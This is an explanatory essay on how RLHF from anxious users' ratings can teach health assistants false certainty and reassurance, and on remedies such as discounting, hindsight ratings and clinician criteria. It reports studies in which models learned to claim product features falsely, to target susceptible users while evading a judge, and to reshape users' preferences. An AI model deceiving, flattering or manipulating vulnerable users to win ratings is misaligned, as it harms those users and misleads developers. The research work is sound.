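If lowering the weight doesn't help, a developer can set it to zero and drop the ratings. The reward model then learns only from calm users' comparisons. If it treats frightened users the same way, the certain answer falls to 16% for everyone. But it then extrapolates to people whose ratings it was not trained on, with no evidence about which explanations they found clear or which tone upset them. If the detector misses a tenth of anxious users' comparisons, those stay in the data and still favour certainty nine times out of ten, and a reward model that recognises anxiety better than the detector can learn from them.

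*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* shows how much dropping raters can change the data. In a dataset where people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100, the less consistent annotators tended to see less harm. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The paper leaves open whether such filtering produces a better reward model. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer couldn't have used them to screen these people out in advance.

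Another option is to have an AI judge assess the answer instead of the user. The judge can veto a highly rated conversation before training if the assistant claimed more certainty than the facts support. This also protects calm users and requires no guess about anyone's mental state. But in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, training still produced harmful or subtly evasive behaviour despite the vetoes, and in most environments the judge discarded a large share of the conversations. A developer would have to pay for every check and would lose much of the free data that made user feedback attractive.

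The last option is to hide signs of vulnerability from the reward model. The developer could remove the user's stored profile and rewrite "I'm begging you, I can't sleep, is this ALS??" as "My calf has been twitching for two weeks. Could it be ALS?" The assistant would still see the original message. The reward model would score an answer the same way whether the user was frightened or calm, so the assistant would have no incentive to give frightened and calm users different levels of certainty.

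Harry and colleagues similarly argue that an assistant should adapt to the user's state, but that a reward model should give the same answer the same score whoever the user is. They tested three public reward models by adding a description of a distressed, vulnerable user to 127 questions. One model's scores for the same answers rose by 0.76 standard deviations, while the other two's fell by 1.08 and 1.12.

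This is weaker evidence of bias against distressed people than it seems. In the two models whose scores fell, describing the user as driven and assertive lowered scores by similar amounts (1.11 and 1.02), so the models may have been reacting to any description of the user. The researchers also scored only one answer to each question. If a description raises or lowers every answer's score equally, the gaps between answers stay the same, and so does the policy that training favours.

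Hiding signs of fear from the reward model has a drawback, because some of them should affect the score. If the model's input doesn't show that a user is terrified, the model can't reward the assistant for being gentle. It also can't reward a different answer the fifth time a user asks the same question if the earlier times are hidden.

The signs are also hard to hide. Williams and colleagues' models recognised susceptible users from a favourite colour or a later reply. In a reward model, the answers themselves could reveal the user's distress, for instance if one begins "I can hear how frightened you are". In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) warn that recommender systems can detect vulnerabilities such as depression or gambling addiction without anyone intending it. They call for tests of whether a model has formed an internal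 representation of vulnerability and whether it treats vulnerable people differently.

A harm judge may need the signs of distress that should be withheld from the reward model. When Williams and colleagues hid the description of a user as gullible, their judge no longer labeled some milder encouragement, such as to overeat or overspend, as harmful. So a developer who removes signs of distress from the whole training process could make harm harder to detect.

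Hiding the signs of anxiety fixes the flaw in weighting, because the reward model can no longer learn a separate preference for anxious users. The table compares the options in the example. It assumes that the reward model can recognise anxious users unless the developer hides those signs, that detection and hiding work perfectly, and that a reward model trained without anxious users' ratings treats anxious users like calm ones. The table omits the veto because its effect would depend on the judge.

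| Method | Calm users get the certain answer | Anxious users get the certain answer |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 16% | 99% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 16% | 99% |
| Dropping anxious users' ratings | 16% | 16% |
| Hiding signs of anxiety | 58% | 58% |
| Hiding signs, with a weight of 0.5 | 40% | 40% |

Hiding is also worse for calm users, who mostly prefer the measured answer but get the certain one more often than they otherwise would, because everyone now shares one policy.

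A successful method might also look like a failure in standard tests. Developers often check a reward model by how well it predicts ratings kept out of training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this check can't reveal a bias if the same affected raters supplied those ratings. A reward model corrected for the effect of fear would predict frightened users' choices less well, and so score lower.

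### Most of the people flagged may be calm

Suppose 5% of an assistant's conversations involve distress, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind of conversation, distressed and ordinary. Out of 1,000 conversations, 50 involve distress, and the detector flags 45 of them. It also mistakenly flags 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. Only 45 of the 140 flagged conversations, or 32%, involve distress.

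The same detector does much better where distress is common. If 40% of comparisons about symptoms come from anxious users, as in the example, 86% of the comparisons it flags come from anxious users. A developer could therefore apply the discount only to health questions. Requiring a second sign of distress would also help. If repeated questions were an equally accurate sign and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81% of the conversations with both signs would involve distress, even at the original rate of 5%. However, the developer would miss 19% of distressed conversations instead of 10%. The errors of real signs would overlap, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

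Such errors change the weighted average only slightly. If 40% of comparisons come from anxious users, the reward model can't tell the groups apart, and everything the detector flags gets a weight of 0.5, the certain answer wins 47% of the weighted comparisons, compared with 45% under perfect detection. The errors do more harm to the calm people whose ratings lose half their influence by mistake. If the mistakes were random, each person would lose a little influence, but the detector might repeatedly flag people who write emotionally and miss frightened people who write only a dry list of symptoms.

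### What anxious users could lose

Giving less weight to ratings made in distress reduces people's influence over the assistant when they may be relying on it most. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* says that whose judgements count is a political question. It also warns that a health assistant could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Both concerns apply here, and a developer who takes only the second seriously could end up ignoring anxious people altogether.

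Frequent users start with extra influence, so reducing anxious users' weight to 1/6 in the example only gives them the same influence as everyone else. Reducing it further needs a better justification than their distress, especially since some of them would still want reassurance when calm.

A developer could also limit the discount to comparisons in which one answer claims more certainty than the other. When both answers claim the same certainty, a frightened person's choice would keep its full weight. The developer could still learn that frightened people want a shorter answer, or want the warning signs listed first.

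A frightened person's complaint may be correct. Suppose a woman writes in a panic that she has been short of breath since yesterday, and the assistant tells her it sounds like anxiety. She gives the answer a thumbs-down. A detector flags her as distressed, so her rating counts half as much, even though she correctly rejected a dangerous answer.

Discounting only approval, and leaving complaints at full weight, can still push training towards certainty. An anxious user may give a thumbs-down to a careful answer because it wouldn't promise that he was well. A person or a model therefore has to check what was wrong with the answer. If the assistant dismissed a symptom it should have taken seriously, the complaint should count in full, however upset the user was.

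Real illness makes this harder because sick people have good reasons to be afraid. About a third of the cancer patients in remission whom Stark and colleagues studied had high health anxiety. A filter for anxious writing could therefore remove ratings from people whose experience of medical answers is especially valuable. A developer could exempt any conversation that mentions a new symptom, which would protect the woman who is short of breath. It wouldn't protect a man who asks about the same cough for the third time because it hasn't gone away. He looks like someone seeking reassurance, although how long the cough has lasted is new medical information. No published study appears to have measured how often a distress filter would discount people who turn out to be ill.

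Finally, detecting distress means inferring something about a person's mental health. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companion apps, notes that a company can estimate or verify a user's age but often can't observe vulnerability directly, so it may have to infer it from very sensitive signals. The study recommends against lasting psychological profiles. It suggests asking people to choose a category for why they are using the app when they sign up, or using limited indicators of risk that don't amount to a diagnosis. An assistant could similarly offer an optional setting such as "I tend to worry about my health", though people who don't recognise their own anxiety wouldn't turn it on.

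Even if the developer deletes the detector's label after calculating the weight, a stored weight of 0.5 shows that the detector flagged the conversation. The developer could instead discard half of the flagged comparisons at random and keep the others at full weight. On average, this has the same effect on the loss, and the remaining data doesn't show whom the detector flagged. But the detector still has to read everyone's conversations.

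The tests that Strümke and colleagues want would also require some information about who is vulnerable, so that researchers could check whether a model treats those people differently. Volunteers could fill in a health anxiety questionnaire and agree to let researchers use their conversations for these tests. The most sensitive data would then come only from people who had consented, though volunteers may differ from the people most at risk.

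## Asking people later and rewarding what helps them

A developer that gives less weight to a frightened person's rating still needs a better signal. It could ask the man with the twitching calf about the midnight answer a week later, or ask clinicians to judge that answer. It could also write down what a good answer to a frightened person contains and reward answers that match. Nobody appears to have trained an assistant in any of these ways and then measured the effect on people who seek reassurance. The nearest evidence comes from shopping chatbots, small user studies and therapy.

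### Showing people the outcome before they rate

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested hindsight on chatbots that give advice, mainly about shopping. A simulated customer wants, for example, a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see the details of the three televisions on offer, so the customer asks it questions and then buys one or none. In standard training, the customer compares two such chats right after deciding. In hindsight training, a language model first simulates what happens next, so the customer knows whether the television has 8K before choosing the better chat.

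The researchers also measured the customer's real benefit. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a television without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable one scored up to 1, with less for overpaying. They trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on 10,000 comparisons of each kind. After training on immediate comparisons, customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their real benefit fell to −0.71 because the chatbot had learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. After training on hindsight comparisons, satisfaction was 0.41 and real benefit was 0.18.

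Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots, trained in these two ways from a newer model. Right after the chat, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the other 3.69. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, which the researchers measured by letting buyers return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

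Hindsight helps here because an immediate rating depends on the customer's expectations, which the chatbot can inflate. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't need to see the chat, so nothing the chatbot writes can change whether the television has 8K. Even when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, crudely, the benefit was still positive, at 0.12.

Hindsight has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove how much this can matter. If people's experience after two different chats is compared for only N further steps, the error in the comparison is at most

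γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst values a single step can have, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. Suppose that each day scores between 0 (terrified) and 1 (calm) and counts 90% as much as the previous day. A rating that takes in only the first day could then miss a difference of up to 9 points between two answers. After a week the limit is 4.3, and after a month 0.4. These are worst cases. In the gastroscopy study, the most health-anxious patients' worry was back within 24 hours, so a rating a few days later would have caught most of what went wrong.

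The method doesn't carry over to health anxiety unchanged. Calf twitching is usually harmless, so if the simulated outcome were a diagnosis, "You do not have ALS" would almost always be correct, and training would reward that flat answer even though its certainty had no basis. The simulated outcome has to be the man's fear at six in the morning and his urge to ask again. But the answer affects that fear, so the simulation has to include the chat, and if it wrongly predicted that relief lasts, training would keep rewarding over-reassurance. For now, asking him later how he felt is safer than simulating it.

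### Late ratings from real users

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tested this with eight people for two weeks. A browser extension asked them to rate a chat immediately and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of 182 conversations, 71 got both ratings. In 40 of these, people changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer, and in 32 of those they lowered it. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy no longer applied.

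Ratings of accuracy and clarity also mostly fell, but trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change, and barely so (p = 0.045). About 69% of the chats were about homework, and symptoms weren't among the topics the extension tracked. The later ratings may not be more accurate, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they should have seen it coming. The researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

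Health worries also lack a natural moment for the second question. Someone who books a hotel gets a confirmation, but the man gets no similar notice that his calf was fine. The app would have to ask after a fixed time, and a message saying "Last week you asked about ALS" could revive a fear that had gone away. To avoid this, a developer could ask about the previous week in general and let him choose whether to look at the old conversation.

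Suppose, with invented numbers, that anxious users prefer the flatly certain answer 90% of the time at once, but only 35% of the time when they see both answers again a week later. If the immediate choices carry a share s of the total weight, the certain answer wins

0.9s + 0.35(1 − s)

of the weighted comparisons. It loses its majority when s falls below 0.15/0.55, or about 27%. The last column below uses the same assumptions as the earlier examples, with β at 0.5 and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

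| Weight on immediate choices | Share won by the certain answer | How often the best policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 63% | 74% |
| 27% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 41% | 32% |
| 0% | 35% | 22% |

Unlike a simple discount, asking people later works even if the reward model can recognise anxious users, because the later choices concern the same people and contradict the earlier ones.

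Late choices are hard to collect. If only 5% of people answer a week later, each late choice has to count more than 53 times as much as an immediate one to bring the immediate share below 27%, so a few odd replies could sway the result. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Someone who found the flat answer useless may have left for another app, while someone who relies on it every night can still be asked. If 10% of those who still prefer the certain answer reply, but only 4% of the others, then 57% of the replies favour the certain answer and no weighting can make the measured answer win.

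A random sample would help more than collecting additional volunteered ratings. If a developer picked 400 anxious users at random and persuaded nearly all of them to answer, it could estimate the true 35% to within about 5 percentage points. It could also randomly assign each person one of the two answers, then ask a week later how worried they are and how often they sought reassurance from any source, including doctors, relatives and search engines. People wouldn't have to judge the answer, which avoids some of the problems of memory and hindsight. Zaboski and colleagues warn that someone who stops asking a chatbot may take the same question elsewhere, and that would look like a success in the app's own records.

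### Treating the rating as an unreliable account

A thumbs-up is a user's report of what helped, and clinicians often have to decide how far to rely on such reports from patients. In *When AI Colludes*, the psychiatrist Tahseen (2026) compares training on users' ratings to what psychiatrists call collusion. A clinician colludes by accepting a patient's unreliable account without checking it against observation, other people's accounts or the usual course of the illness. Failing to check counts as a mistake even when the patient is completely honest.

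Tahseen argues that something like collusion can arise in an AI system when three conditions hold:

1. Nobody has assessed how reliable the source of the input is.
2. Training or design rewards agreement with that input.
3. Nothing else corroborates it.

All three conditions can hold for the midnight thumbs-up: nobody asks whether fear explains it, training makes similar answers more likely, and nobody learns what happened at six. A later rating would provide some of the missing corroboration.

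Tahseen sets out the comparison's limits. An AI system has no intentions and no professional duty to a particular patient. The "patient" is millions of unidentified users, and the "clinician" is a scattered group of people who select data and label answers. Tahseen also thinks the comparison fits preference data and live conversations much better than pretraining text, where nobody rewards agreement.

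Tahseen proposes that clinicians help write criteria for labelling preference data. The criteria would specify when an annotator should prefer an answer that challenges a distorted account over one that affirms it. The developer would publish the criteria, report how often annotators agreed when applying them, and test the model before and after training on the new labels. Tahseen also wants bodies that set standards for trustworthy AI to require a check on the reliability of self-report. In Tahseen's view, existing safeguards are incomplete because a developer can write principles about honesty and helpfulness without telling a model what to do when someone's account of their own situation is unreliable.

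This is a proposal without data, and Tahseen says that whether clinicians' involvement would make models safer is an open question.

For health anxiety, the rule about challenging distorted accounts would need rewriting. An annotator who followed it literally could prefer "You do not have ALS", because that answer contradicts the man's fear. Tahseen singles out psychosis, mania, crisis and secondary gain (when a patient has something to gain from appearing ill) for the criteria. Criteria for anxious users would have to address certainty and repetition. Annotators could check whether the answer claims more than anyone can know from a typed description, and whether it repeats a guarantee that no longer reassures the user.

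### When the experts disagree

Clinicians' labels are useful only if they measure something more stable than one clinician's taste. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented mental health messages, including messages from people with OCD. After practising for 90 minutes with a shared set of definitions, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

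The psychiatrists' agreement was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts and less about answers that might reinforce obsessive behaviour, but the overall results give no reason to expect consistent labels for reassurance.

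Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists wanted different things, so averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds. One asked first whether an answer could hurt somebody. Another worried about a "safe" answer "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The third wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 92% of the answers a 2 for how well they set boundaries.

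Some of this disagreement would matter less in preference training. If one psychiatrist marks every answer a point lower than another, they can still choose the same answer from a pair. But a psychiatrist who gives almost every answer a 2 hardly ranks them. The study also didn't test choices between pairs.

The Star (2025) reports agreement of 71–77% among experts who rated answers for OpenAI. Simple percentages can mislead because they include agreement by chance. If two experts each passed 80% of answers at random, they would agree 68% of the time. Experts may still find it easier to agree on coarser questions. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) checked agreement among three experts by reducing their five-point scores to adequate or inadequate.

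For reassurance, a developer could ask clinicians an even narrower question, such as whether an answer promises that the user is well. Clinicians with different philosophies could agree on that. They would probably still disagree about how warm the answer should be, and users can help settle that.

### A written target for the answer

A developer can turn the clinical findings into a target with four parts. The assistant gives the information once, says what remains uncertain, points out the pattern if the user asks again, and offers support instead of another guarantee.

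At midnight, the man would get the measured answer, including which signs mean he should see a doctor. If he asked again at six with nothing new, the assistant would refer him back to that answer. It would point out that the relief had worn off once and might again, and offer to help him get through the next hour. If he mentioned that his leg had given way on the stairs, it would treat this as a new medical question and tell him to get it checked promptly.

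The reward would have to depend on the whole exchange. Information that deserves a high score at midnight deserves a lower one if it is the entire reply at six, and a judge who sees only the last message can't distinguish the two cases. Neither can the assistant if the man opens a new chat and it has no memory of the old one. The reward also has to allow for people who repeat a question because they didn't understand the answer. They need a clearer explanation, and telling them they were seeking reassurance would be wrong and insulting.

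Therapists have long treated excessive reassurance-seeking with exposure therapy, in which they ask the patient not to seek reassurance and the family not to give it. Zaboski and colleagues describe this therapy as the psychological treatment for OCD with the most extensive support, and cite meta-analyses that found large effects. But those patients have agreed to the treatment and have a therapist to help them through it, while a chatbot that suddenly stops answering gives the user no choice and no support.

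The psychologists Halldorsson and Salkovskis suggest helping people move from seeking reassurance to seeking support. The patient compares two explanations, for example that he has a serious disease or that his problem is worrying about disease. Support fits the second explanation because it acknowledges distress without treating the danger as real. They cite a pilot study of couple therapy for OCD by Abramowitz and colleagues, in which partners learned to give support in ways the patient would like, without reassuring the patient or helping with rituals. The treatment combined several elements, so the study can't show what replacing reassurance achieved by itself. In 2017, Halldorsson and Salkovskis knew of no comparable treatment for health anxiety and thought that how best to use support in therapy was still an open question.

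They also cite Salkovskis and Kobori, who found, in contrast, that people with OCD felt better after getting reassurance than after not getting it, although the benefit faded. If an assistant withholds a guarantee, some users will therefore probably feel worse at first and rate it lower.

Zaboski and colleagues have proposed steps, which nobody has evaluated, for patients who use AI for reassurance. A patient might start by allowing himself one question, with no follow-ups and no rephrasing to get a more certain answer. Later he would make small decisions before consulting the chatbot, and then without consulting it. He could also instruct the chatbot to decline requests for reassurance or refer him to his therapist. But chatbots don't always follow such instructions, he can open a new session, and checking that the block still works could become a new compulsion.

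The same proposal contains a useful test for developers who want to reward support without rewarding the ritual. Someone using a chatbot as an aid stops when the task is done, while someone seeking reassurance stops when the answer feels right. The man's task is finished once the chatbot has helped him write down what to tell his doctor, but going through the early signs of ALS until he feels calm has no end point.

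### Coldness and missed emergencies

Barkhuff suggests that chatbots could refuse to answer a question the user keeps repeating, or pause a conversation that has lasted for hours. A plain refusal would be easy to build, but it could leave people alone when they are most frightened. Zaboski and colleagues think that chatbots answer too readily, but they also write that an "environment that never answers is not optimal". The target avoids some of this coldness because the assistant withholds only the guarantee and can still be kind, stay in the conversation and repeat the warning signs.

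Missing an emergency would be worse than giving a cold answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of repeated health questions mention a real change, and that the assistant overlooks a tenth of those changes. In a million repeated questions, it would mistake 2,000 reports of a real change for mere reassurance-seeking. So the assistant has to check for changes before it points out any pattern of reassurance-seeking. But asking an anxious person to inspect their body again could feed the worry. The assistant could instead ask whether any of the warning signs it already listed have appeared. Training should penalize a missed warning sign far more than an unnecessary repetition.

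### Emotional reliance in OpenAI's tests

Published targets for distressed users have so far focused on other dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced by 65–80% the number of answers that fell short of its standards. The work targeted signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of answers about psychosis that followed the rules rose from 27% to 92%. The Star puts the reduction for emotional reliance at 80%. Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said that GPT-5 was better than its predecessor at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance.

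These results show that a developer can write down a standard for vulnerable users, train towards it and measure a large change on its own tests. We can learn much less from them about reassurance. Someone who asks about ALS five times a night may feel no attachment to the chatbot and be just as willing to ask a search engine. Zaboski and colleagues are developing an interview to assess how patients use AI, with separate scales for emotional reliance and reassurance-seeking. They expect the two to overlap, but a test of one could easily miss the other.

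Repeated reassurance is visible only across several messages or visits. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT detect risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. A similar summary could record that a user has asked about the same twitch four times and that nothing has changed, though it would also be a record of the user's anxiety.

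### When the later rating rewards changing the person

A later rating can reward a model for helping someone, but also for making them easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, no longer minding, and truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

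A model trained on ratings collected a week later could please the man with the twitching calf in a similar way. It could help him tolerate doubt, which is what the developer wants. It could also persuade him that only the assistant understands him, or that bodily symptoms never matter, including leg weakness that would need a doctor. In each case he might be calm and grateful a week later.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a mathematical model in which the way a person scores events changes over time, partly because of what the AI does. In their simplest example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one and scores it −100, but it converts him, and he scores each later one +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time, converting him raises the total from the third step onwards. If the final Bob scores everything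 that happened, converting him raises the total after a single step, because he no longer scores the first theory −100. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche for influence incentives".

Choosing a different delay doesn't solve the problem. A model optimized for outcomes a minute ahead has little time to change anybody, but its reward doesn't reflect that relief wears off. Extending the horizon to months accounts for this, but also gives the model time to reshape what the user wants. Relying on the man's original preferences has a drawback too, because at midnight he wants certainty, and a model that always satisfied that wish would never help him outgrow it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and every one either leaves room for unwanted influence or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing useful.

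The shopping experiments don't contradict this. Liang and colleagues removed the chatbot's incentive to mislead customers about televisions, but they had fixed in advance what each customer wanted, so the chatbot couldn't earn a better rating by persuading someone to stop caring about 8K. A frightened person's wishes are less fixed, and changing them is sometimes the purpose of therapy. If OpenAI gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, as it promises in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it therefore also needs to limit how a model may produce that satisfaction.

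One such limit is to use late ratings only to choose among answers that clinicians have already accepted as accurate and safe. The model could then learn which explanation leaves people calmer a week later, while an answer that told the man to ignore a weak leg would never qualify. The developer could also track outcomes that the model can't improve just by pleasing the user, such as whether people with warning signs saw a doctor. These measures would leave less room for harmful influence, but still some. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models drifted towards what susceptible users rewarded even when a judge had removed the answers it recognised as harmful.
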